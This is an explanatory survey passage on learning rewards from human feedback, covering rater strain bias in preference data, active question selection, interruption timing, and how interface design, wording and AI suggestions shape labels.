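To test the effect of cognitive load directly, researchers could give half the teachers a second task while keeping the questions and learning software the same. They would then check the accuracy of each teacher's answers and train a separate learner on each teacher's labels. If the loaded teachers made more mistakes but their learners performed equally well, the software would have compensated for them. The test would also show whether loaded teachers give fewer labels, which can hurt a learner even when every label is correct.

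### Strain that many raters share

Raters who compare a language model's answers may spend hours reading about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could change what raters prefer. They suggest that distressed raters might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation over ones that suggest practical help. Their proposal covers raters' emotions as well as cognitive load.

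The hypothesis that psychological strain changes annotators' preference labels is still untested. The evidence that annotation work causes such strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence of an effect on preference labels, and they don't claim that strain has affected any particular model.

Their model shows why collecting more labels would not remove such a bias. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the validating answer, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the fraction of labels that come from strained raters. The average preference in the data is then:

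p = p₀ + fδ

Suppose raters choose the validating answer 50% of the time when unstrained and 65% of the time when strained, and 20% of the labels come from strained raters. The validating answer is then chosen in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53% of labels. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would still give an average of 53%, because the changes caused by strain, unlike random mistakes, all favour the validating answer.

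This would happen even if the raters worked independently. Shared conditions create a further problem because raters with the same employer, schedule and material may give similar answers. The data then contain fewer independent judgements than the number of raters suggests:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the number of raters, n is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similar answers are within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. The average is still 53%, but its standard error rises from about 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, which makes the three-point bias much harder to detect. These values are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured ρ for raters of this kind.

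A small bias in the labels could grow during training. In the logistic preference model, raising the rate at which the validating answer is preferred from 50% to 53% gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of the validating answer relative to the other are multiplied by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. The real effect would depend on how the model was trained and on the rewards for all its other possible answers.

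Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem, because those labels would have the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating answers increases with their exposure to distressing material. Checking this would require records of what each rater had seen and chosen over time, which companies generally don't publish.

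A planned pilot study would compare three versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available language model, from different stages of its training to measure whether answers to distressed users become more validating after preference training. The study couldn't show that human strain caused any increase, since developers may deliberately train a model to sound warm. Another language model, GPT-4o, also supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so any bias from strained people might have reached Tulu 3 only indirectly. Comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions could test the cause more directly, but that experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the participants.

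## Choosing what to ask and when

A worker may have time for only twenty questions in a shift, and may answer the last few less carefully. The robot can learn more from those twenty if its software chooses them well. The choice matters most for comparisons because, as Bıyık points out, each one carries little information. Letting the learner choose its own questions is called active learning.

### Scoring a question before asking it

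The software starts with a set of reward functions the teacher might have, each with a probability. For every question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer would be under each reward function, usually with the logistic preference model. It uses these predictions to score each question and asks the one with the highest score. After the teacher answers, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the reward functions that best predicted the answer, then scores the remaining questions again.

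Suppose a warehouse robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Either the worker cares mainly about speed, or the worker cares mainly about distance from people. The robot could show three pairs of clips:

| Query | Chance of answering A if the worker wants speed | Chance of answering A if the worker wants distance | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two almost identical deliveries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
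| 2. A: fast and close to people. B: slow and far from them | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 3. A: places the jar upright. B: drops it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0 bits |

Volume removal measures how much probability an answer takes away. When the worker answers, the software multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability it gave to that answer. The total drops below 1, and the score is the average size of the drop, before the software rescales the total:

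volume removal = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

P(answer) is the probability of an answer averaged over the reward functions, and the sum runs over all the answers. In queries 1 and 2, the average probability of each answer is 0.5, so both score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. But an answer to query 1 shrinks the probabilities of both reward functions by the same factor, so after rescaling, each is still 50%. If the worker picks A in query 2, the probability that they want speed rises to 90%.

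Information gain is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function, and it represents how unsure the teacher would be. For query 1, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For query 2, they are 1 and 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

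The formula subtracts the teacher's uncertainty, so it favours questions that people can answer confidently. But the robot gains nothing from an easy question like query 3, which almost everyone would answer the same way. A question scores high only if the possible reward functions predict different answers and each predicts its answer with confidence.

If teachers never hesitated or made mistakes, the second term would be zero, and both scores would favour questions that split the probability in half.

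### Easy questions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a useless question, one that offers the teacher K identical clips, gets the highest possible volume removal score for K clips, 1 − 1/K. Earlier systems that used volume removal still worked because their search methods usually found other, more informative questions. But those questions could be very hard to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask the teacher to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

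Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. The software chose from 500,000 possible questions, and simulated teachers answered according to the logistic model. Learning was faster with information gain on every task. Information gain also produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions, so much of the difference in difficulty came from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions. Adding an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers. It also helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer got the top score, but information gain still did better.

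In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 about a real robot that reached past obstacles. Each score supplied 15 of the 30 questions, which appeared in random order. People rated the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned from the information gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers didn't test the final behaviour on the real robot or include random questions for comparison in the user studies. Participants also ranked each task's features beforehand, which may have made every question easier than it would be for someone new to the task.

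"Easy" here means only that the logistic model predicts a confident answer, which it does whenever two options differ a lot in reward. A rater may still need ten minutes to compare two long reports, even if one is much better than the other. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

### When to stop asking

Each answer takes the teacher time, so a designer can subtract a penalty, c, from the information gain of each question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop asking when every remaining question's gain is smaller than its penalty.

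Suppose the robot keeps asking questions like query 2 only while the expected gain exceeds 0.1 bits, and the worker keeps choosing the fast delivery. The first question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. After the answer, the probability that the worker wants speed is 90%, and the expected gain from a second question is 0.21 bits. After a second answer for speed, the probability is 98.8% and the expected gain from a third question is only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer had contradicted the first, the probability would have returned to 50% and the robot would have continued.

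The proof works because earlier questions can't, on average, make a later question more informative. So if no single question is informative enough to justify asking it now, no series of questions will be either.

A person's time is hard to express in bits. Bıyık and colleagues set this value using 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others, and the software stopped close to the best moment. They didn't test the rule with people, because everyone in their human studies answered a fixed number of questions. The rule also can't detect when every reward function in the range is wrong. In that case, the robot may assign a high probability to the least bad one and stop asking.

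### Questions in the middle of a task

Information gain measures how much the robot learns from an answer, whether or not the answer would change what it does next. This makes it suitable for choosing questions in a training session before the work begins. During a delivery, a robot should interrupt someone only if the answer could change its actions.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use the expected value of information. The robot asks the teacher to choose between two actions it could take immediately. The score is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action without asking:

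value of asking = Σ P(answer) × maxₐ E[Q(s, a) | answer] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a)]

The software learns the action values Q(s, a) in advance for many possible preferences. The robot asks only if the score exceeds a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose the robot is behind a slow trolley. If the worker wants speed, overtaking is worth 10 and waiting 4. If the worker wants caution, overtaking is worth 0 and waiting 8. If both preferences are equally likely, waiting has the higher average value, 6 against 5. Suppose the robot can ask, and the worker's answer would be right 90% of the time. If the worker says "overtake", overtaking is worth 9 on average, and if the worker says "wait", waiting is worth 7.6. Asking therefore raises the average value from 6 to 8.3, a gain of 2.3 points. In an empty aisle, the same question would give the robot just as much information about the worker, but its value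 would be zero because there is nothing to overtake.

Myers and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives in a driving simulation with 22 people. Each person first stated a preferred speed and lane, then answered the car's questions over five drives with each method. The car asked at random moments under one alternative and, under the other, whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action.

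| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated on consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The new method got significantly better ratings than random timing on all five survey questions. It got significantly better ratings than the uncertainty method only on the question about important decision points. The uncertainty method mostly repeated questions, probably because an answer often left the car uncertain, which triggered the same question again.

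Myers and colleagues assume that people can answer instantly, but a driver who needs four seconds to decide whether to overtake may miss the gap. The researchers suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

### Asking which feature matters

A comparison shows which clip the teacher prefers but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a follow-up question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? In their driving task, the seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. They model the answer with a formula like the one for comparisons:

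P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

Suppose two clips differ by 2 units in speed and 1 unit in distance from people. If the worker gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3, speed contributes 2 and distance contributes 3. With β = 1 and no other differences, the worker names distance 73% of the time. A worker who gave both features a weight of 1 would name speed 73% of the time, so the answer helps distinguish the two workers even if both chose the same clip.

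Ten students answered 20 comparisons with the follow-up question and 20 without it. They then watched two drives in each of ten new situations, one from each learned reward function, and chose the drive from the reward function learned with follow-ups 74% of the time. Both sets had the same number of queries, but the one with follow-ups took more effort because each query required two answers.

The follow-up question may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a small pilot study, the estimated rationality parameter was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. For two clips that differ by half a point, that raises the chance of a correct choice from 69% to 94%. However, the software selected different clips for the two conditions. When it asked feature questions, it chose pairs that differed in only a few features so that the follow-up answer would be useful, and such pairs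 are probably easier to compare.

In simulations by Basu and colleagues, letting users answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning. In one test, the total probability on reward functions close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8. It fell to 0.23 when the question selection method also accounted for the possibility of "I don't know" answers. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, which they used to select questions, works badly with that model of the user.

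People ask mostly about features when they are learning a task themselves. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people videos of simple tasks with coloured shapes and let them ask whatever they wanted. Each person asked roughly 41 questions. Of these questions, 82% were about a feature, such as whether the top layer had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Many people physically showed what they meant, including one who tried several grips on a block while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do this too, which helps when a feature is hard to name, such as the angle of its wrist.

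Demonstrations can suggest which feature to ask about. If a worker always keeps jars 30 cm from people but carries them at very different heights, distance probably matters to the worker. Height may not matter, or the worker may have neglected it, so it makes sense to ask about height.

### Choosing between kinds of question

In a second study by Cakmak and Thomaz, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. Simon then asked them two questions about each skill.

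| Kind of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Total | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14 s | 3 s | 17 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration: "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7 s | 24 s | 31 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature: "Can I pour at different heights?" | 10 s | 7 s | 17 s | 13 | 5 |

The difference in perceived smartness was statistically significant, but the difference in ease was not. Each kind of question always went with the same skill, so part of any difference could come from the skill. The average time for feature questions includes several people who misunderstood Simon and needed the question repeated, and without them it was 4 seconds.

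These times show why the choice between a demonstration and a yes-or-no label depends on whether the designer wants to save answering time or shorten the whole exchange. Suppose a demonstration provides 3 bits of information and a label 0.8 bits (both invented figures). The label then provides about twice as much information per second of answering (0.27 bits against 0.13), but the demonstration provides twice as much per second of the whole exchange (0.10 bits against 0.05), because Simon has to perform the entire movement before the teacher can label it.

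Yes-or-no answers can also leave out a condition. One participant approved a way of pouring, then wrote in the survey that it would only work with a full box of cereal.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) calculates information gain in the same way for demonstrations, preferences and corrections, so it can compare them and choose the kind of interaction as well as the specific question. The designer can also assign a penalty to each kind of interaction, so a robot in a busy warehouse could avoid demonstrations unless they were much more informative.

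Bullard's *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning* (2019) uses a different score. The robot has to learn to recognize objects for packing or preparing a lunch, such as fruit and drinks. It can request an example of an object, ask for the name of an object it sees, or ask which features distinguish the objects. The software scores its current state by combining how well it can tell the objects apart with how evenly its examples cover them. It measures evenness by dividing the number of examples of the rarest object by the number for the most common, so two drinks and six pieces of fruit score 0.33. It then predicts the score after each possible question and asks nothing if no question would raise it.

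In the lunch-packing task, strategies that deliberately combined different kinds of question levelled off after about 20 questions, while strategies that used only one kind needed 40 or more. Much of this benefit came from the question about features. A strategy that picked questions at random improved sharply as soon as that question came up.

The option of not asking a question helped most when the scene changed slowly. In the lunch-preparation task, each strategy could ask 60 questions, and the objects changed every 20 turns. The other strategies asked a question every turn, so they ran out after three versions of the scene. Bullard's method spread its questions over 374 turns in one example, which covered 19 versions, and it was significantly more accurate than the others after 50 questions. But about half of its questions in that setting were requests for examples, which take more effort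 from the teacher. One of the researchers acted as the teacher, so the tests don't show how other people would respond to that many requests.

### Who controls the timing

People may dislike a steady stream of questions even if every question is useful. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, asked 24 people to teach the robot Simon concepts such as "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. There were 552 possible arrangements of two paper shapes. Everyone first taught a version that asked no questions and then three that did. One asked after every example. Another asked only after an example that taught it nothing new, or when more than 80% of the arrangements would teach it nothing. The third asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

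Only six of the 24 people taught the silent robot the concept exactly. The robot learned significantly better in all three versions that asked questions, and those three did not differ significantly from each other. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the silent version always came first. The concept also differed between versions.

The teachers' experience did depend on timing. They rated who was in control on a scale from 1 (completely the teacher) to 7 (completely Simon), and the version that asked after every example averaged 4.46, significantly higher than any other version. Some teachers liked not having to think, while others felt bombarded. When choosing between the other two versions that asked questions, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The rest preferred Simon to take the initiative, often because it was less effort.

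People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer of them, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it sometimes had to ask an uninformative question before it could ask a useful one. This happened more often in the versions that asked less, and some teachers noticed these questions and ignored them. Teachers who had been in charge from the start may also have been less willing to follow Simon's suggestions later.

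Questions didn't save a significant amount of time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. They overestimated the accuracy of the silent robot and underestimated the accuracy of the versions that asked questions, perhaps because a question suggests that the robot still has something to learn. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) warn in *Here's What I've Learned* that a question that is informative for the robot can seem arbitrary to the person and mislead them about what the robot has learned.

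### Predicting workload before asking

The fifth interruption in two minutes may be more tiring than the first, which a fixed penalty per question doesn't account for. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that feeds people and predicts the workload of each question before asking it.

In an online study, a simulated robot interrupted 89 people to ask for help while they did other tasks. The researchers varied the difficulty and timing of the questions and the kind of answer required, and people rated their workload after each question. A linear model then learned to predict these ratings from a person's initial workload and recent questions. Its typical error was about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it gives only a rough idea of how busy a particular person feels.

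The robot has six ways of picking up a piece of food, each with an estimated chance of success and a margin of error. It subtracts the pessimistic estimate for the best action from the optimistic estimate for the second-best, and asks for help if the difference is larger than the predicted workload times a weight, w. Suppose the best action has an estimate of 0.7 ± 0.2 and the second-best 0.5 ± 0.3. The difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With w = 0.5, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.5, since the threshold is then 0.25, but not if recent questions have raised the workload to 0.7, which makes the threshold 0.35.

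Eighteen people tried three versions of the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. One version never asked for help, one always asked, and one used a workload model to decide when to ask. The version with the workload model usually asked for help with the banana and handled the other two foods by itself. The version that never asked almost never managed to pick up the banana. Task success was 26% higher with the workload model than with the version that never asked, and the change in workload was 47% lower than with the version that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant.

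The study can't show that predicting workload was better than just asking less often, because it didn't include a version that asked selectively without the model. A simulation included such a version, with a chance of asking that fell over time, and the workload model achieved higher success (0.41 against 0.37). But on the researchers' combined score for success and workload, the model's lead over always asking was small (0.463 against 0.453) and well within the variation between runs. None of the study's 18 participants had limited mobility. Someone who relies on the robot at every meal might tire of the questions sooner, or might welcome them as a way to stay in control.

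### How selected questions skew the data

Selecting questions, like relying on volunteered feedback, produces an unrepresentative sample of behaviour. Suppose the robot has narrowed the safety limit for placing a jar to between 4 and 6 cm from the edge of a shelf, so it asks only about placements in that range. The worker may label half of them unsafe, although only 1% of the robot's normal placements are. These labels would overstate the robot's error rate and make the reward model look less accurate than it is in normal work, because they cover only difficult cases.

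Choosing which questions to ask doesn't by itself bias what the robot learns about the reward, as long as one of the candidate reward functions is right and the model of the teacher's answers is accurate. If every candidate leaves out something the teacher cares about, the choice of questions can hide the omission. Suppose the teacher dislikes noise, but the reward functions include only speed and distance. Fast deliveries are usually louder, so the teacher keeps choosing slow ones and the robot infers a dislike of speed. A fast, quiet delivery would reveal the mistake, but the software doesn't favor one when selecting questions, because none of its reward functions includes noise.

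Bullard's measure of evenness reduces one kind of skew by keeping any one object from dominating the examples. Designers can also correct the estimated error rate afterwards if the software selects questions with known probabilities. If a borderline placement has a 1 in 2 chance of selection and a routine one has a 1 in 100 chance, each borderline label should count 2 times and each routine label 100 times. This doesn't work if the software always asks the question with the highest score, because routine placements then have no chance of selection and so no labels to reweight. Reserving a few of the twenty questions for random placements would supply some of those labels, although one worker would answer too few to reveal any but large errors.

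## How wording, display and training change the answers

The designer decides what else to show on the screen with the two clips the software has chosen, how to word the question and what to teach people beforehand. Each of these can change which clip a teacher picks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to use these effects to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes they do, rather than looking for a model that fits how people already choose.

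The researchers ran five experiments, four with the delivery van and one with a spaceship on a similar grid. As in the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, online participants learned the rewards before comparing pairs of short clips. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers tried to steer towards a particular standard. The standard was usually partial return (the reward within the clip) or regret (how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones). The researchers counted how often people's answers matched the intended standard. They also trained a reward function on each group's answers and checked how often it led to near-optimal behaviour.

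| What changed | Intended standard | Answers that matched it (control → changed) | Significant shift? | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 49% → 75% | Yes | Better |
| Score displayed | Regret | 56% → 76% | Yes | Better |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 54% → 76% | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 69% → 75% | Yes | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 60% → 86% | Yes | Better |
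| Training, new task | Regret | 73% → 73% | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 55% → 65% | Yes | Better |
| Question | Regret | 70% → 69% | No | Better |
| Question, task with chance | Change in expected return | 68% → 69% | No | Better |
| Question, task with chance | Regret | 66% → 61% | No | Mixed |

The findings in the last column come from the researchers' reading of performance curves, not from significance tests. Every experiment except the one on display had only nine or ten people per group.

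### Displaying a score

In the display experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the clips. Everyone was asked "Which shows better behavior?", and the participants who saw numbers used them without being told to.

Each display moved people's answers towards its own standard. This doesn't seem to be because the numbers reminded people what coins and moves were worth. If a group had understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both preference models better than the other groups' answers did, and no group's did.

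This experiment is only a proof of concept, because an interface needs the reward function to calculate the scores, and a designer who already had that function wouldn't need to ask anyone to compare clips. The interface could display scores from the software's current estimate of the function instead, but that would be risky. If the estimate ignores noise, a loud delivery gets too high a score, and a worker who trusts the score confirms the mistake.

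People don't always follow a displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward appeared above it to help with close calls. In comparisons like the example in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. Every volunteer saw the numbers, so the study can't show how much the numbers influenced them. The van's drivers had also just learned that points were the job's only purpose, whereas most people probably have their own idea of how an arm should open a window.

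### Training people in a standard

Training teachers doesn't require the reward function of the task they will label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to compare clips by the "score so far" (partial return) and another to compare them by the "biggest possible final score". In the study's task, the clip with the higher possible final score also has the lower regret.

Participants calculated these scores for a few clips, studied a worked example and judged practice pairs with feedback. They also learned what to ignore: the partial return group, for example, learned not to favour a van just because it looked likely to score well later. Each person then judged 50 pairs. The question on the screen named the score they had learned to use, so the experiment tested training and wording together.

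Both groups moved towards the standard they had learned. However, the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension survey or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This removed nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of 19 in the partial return group, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning to work out the best possible score may have helped the regret group understand the task. The uneven exclusions also mean that the researchers compared groups that had been filtered to very different degrees.

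Training teachers to follow the partial return model made their answers fit the model much better, but the reward function learned from those answers worked worse. The cause was probably the choice of clips. Most pairs showed two clips of three random moves, but partial return needs some pairs of unequal length, so even answers that fit the model perfectly couldn't supply the missing information. The learned reward functions improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the goal early and the other did not.

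In the transfer experiment, people learned a standard with the van and then applied it to a spaceship with different rewards. People trained in partial return kept using it, but training in regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret after learning two tasks tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group at 1.2. The regret group also rated their own skill at working out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group.

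A rating of 2.4 is close to "very easy", so the calculation may have been a bigger obstacle than fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's answers already agreed with regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic, but they have not yet tested this. The regret group's answers fitted the model no better than the control group's. They still produced a better reward function, though this difference could be due to chance because each group had only ten people.

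### Changing only the question

Changing a question's wording takes almost no effort and requires no training for the people who answer it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a control group, "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret.

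Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted the answers significantly, and it shifted them less than training had. Both new questions led to better reward functions. The researchers chose the wording by a vote among themselves, so other phrasings might work better. They also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment, which makes it hard to say how ordinary raters would respond.

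A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. One group saw the question about decision-making, and another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it had collected. Neither question shifted answers significantly towards its intended standard. The second instead shifted them significantly towards regret. A designer who rewords a question therefore needs to test how the new wording affects answers.

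### Splitting long answers into claims

A rater who compares two long chatbot answers has to read both, remember the first and find the differences. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface to help with this. The language model GPT-4 splits each answer into claims, each with one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. The claims appear in two lists, with less relevant ones in paler text. Lines with keywords connect similar claims across the lists. Raters can still read the original answers and can collapse the lists.

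The researchers first tested the idea on simulated raters. A language model scored 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness, either as a whole or claim by claim, and the researchers used the logistic formula to turn the scores into choices. Splitting the answers into claims helped most when the simulated raters were unreliable (low β).

Some of that benefit may arise because the paper's formulas add up the scores of the claims, whereas a whole answer can score at most 1. If two answers score 0.8 and 0.6 and β = 2, the simulated rater picks the better one 60% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the rater picks the better one 98% of the time without being any better at judging claims.

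The crowd study is stronger evidence. Each of 160 people made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the labels in a public dataset from Anthropic. It was 61.6% with the ordinary interface and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03), or about one more matching answer per 20 comparisons. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

The gain was 6.4 percentage points among the 138 of 160 participants who had not given the highest confidence rating. Some people wrote that DxHF made them more confident in their choices. Others found the extra information distracting, and several preferred the ordinary interface for simple questions.

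An alternative is to ask three people and take the majority answer. If each is right 61.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than one rater with DxHF. But the study excluded people who answered in under ten seconds, so two extra ratings would take at least 20 seconds. DxHF gives a similar improvement in slightly less extra time, and in much less if an ordinary comparison takes a minute.

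In a smaller study, 36 people tried the full interface and two reduced versions, making three comparisons with each. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the fading. Out of 108 comparisons per version, the reduced versions had only one and four fewer correct answers than the full one, which is too small a difference to show which feature matters.

Higher agreement with existing labels may mean that people read more carefully, or only that their answers moved towards the usual opinion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the software that decides what to fade could introduce its own bias. They also consider the interface unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. The lists of claims from a kind answer and a curt one may look the same.

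### Position and sequence

An answer's position on the screen can also affect the choice, although the clearest recent evidence concerns AI raters. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people's choices with those of three language models on pairs shown in random order. People picked the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three models favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. Position may still have influenced individual people, since some may have favoured the first answer and others the second, which would balance out in the average.

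A more direct test is to swap the order of the two answers and ask again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four AI judges and 1,200 pairs. GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Random order stops this bias from favouring either answer on average, but it still leaves random errors in the labels. Suppose a judge picks the second position regardless of content in 30% of pairs and is right about the rest. Half of that 30% will be correct by chance, so the judge is right 85% of the time. Asking in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove the errors, but it would take twice as many judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed clips in random order and also trained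 on a mirrored copy of every comparison. Mirroring keeps the software from learning that one side tends to win, but it doesn't correct the wrong answers that position bias has already caused.

The items a rater has just seen also affect their answers, especially scores on a scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective and got a lower score. In the warehouse, a mediocre placement might get a thumbs-up after ten bad ones. Comparing two clips partly avoids this problem because each clip provides a reference point for the other.

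Random order isn't always the best remedy for sequence effects. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that people rated the emotions in speech as significantly more positive when they judged remarks in context than in random order. Context may have biased these ratings or helped people understand the speaker. Raters should usually judge a chatbot's reply in light of the earlier conversation.

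The layout of the questions can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Annotators who answered both questions on one screen labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive, compared with 33.8% under one of the other arrangements, which changed the order of the questions.

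Software that chooses which questions to ask also chooses their order, so it could create unintended sequence effects. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) looked for such effects in a Facebook survey and found them for a number of questions, but they were usually smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be less than 0.3 points. Where the effects are larger, the paper suggests occasionally asking a random question. Order may also matter less when the right answer is obvious. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) partly supports this idea with experiments in which people checked boxes drawn around faces.

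### Comparing groups of clips

An interface can show many clips instead of two and let the teacher compare them as groups. Ranking four clips supplies six pairwise labels, but one mistake can make several of them wrong. If the teacher ranks the worst clip first, three labels are wrong.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a group interface with a pairwise one, using ten people who had experience of reinforcement learning. Each person gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. The group interface led to better behaviour in seven of the ten sessions. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the group interface would still occur 17% of the time, and the paper doesn't claim statistical significance.

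### Suggestions from an AI

Some interfaces suggest a label for the rater to accept or change. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five annotators labelled quotations with or without suggestions from GPT-4. With suggestions, the labels that at least three annotators chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 81% to 87%, far more than without them. All five annotators were also significantly more likely to agree when the suggested labels were already filled in. The interface therefore raised agreement between raters, which designers often treat as a sign of quality. Because the task was subjective, the experiment can't establish whether the suggestions improved the labels or just replaced the annotators' own.

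The harm is easier to see in tasks with right answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check labels that an AI had added to tables of emissions data. Their accuracy was 68% when the task required them to correct mistakes and 66% when it didn't (p = 0.03). People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they left fewer of its mistakes in place.

An assistant can also provide evidence for the rater to weigh. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave raters an AI fact-checker for cases where it was less accurate than they were. The paper notes that the fact-checker's search results and quotations might still be useful when its conclusion was wrong. A designer could show the evidence and hide the conclusion until the rater has answered.

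### Whether training replaces the teacher's judgement

An AI's suggestion gives the rater an answer, while training in partial return or regret gives the rater a way to choose one. Either can make it unclear whose judgement the label contains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change only how people use their underlying reward function to choose, not the reward function itself. The software then makes fewer errors because people's choices fit its preference model better.

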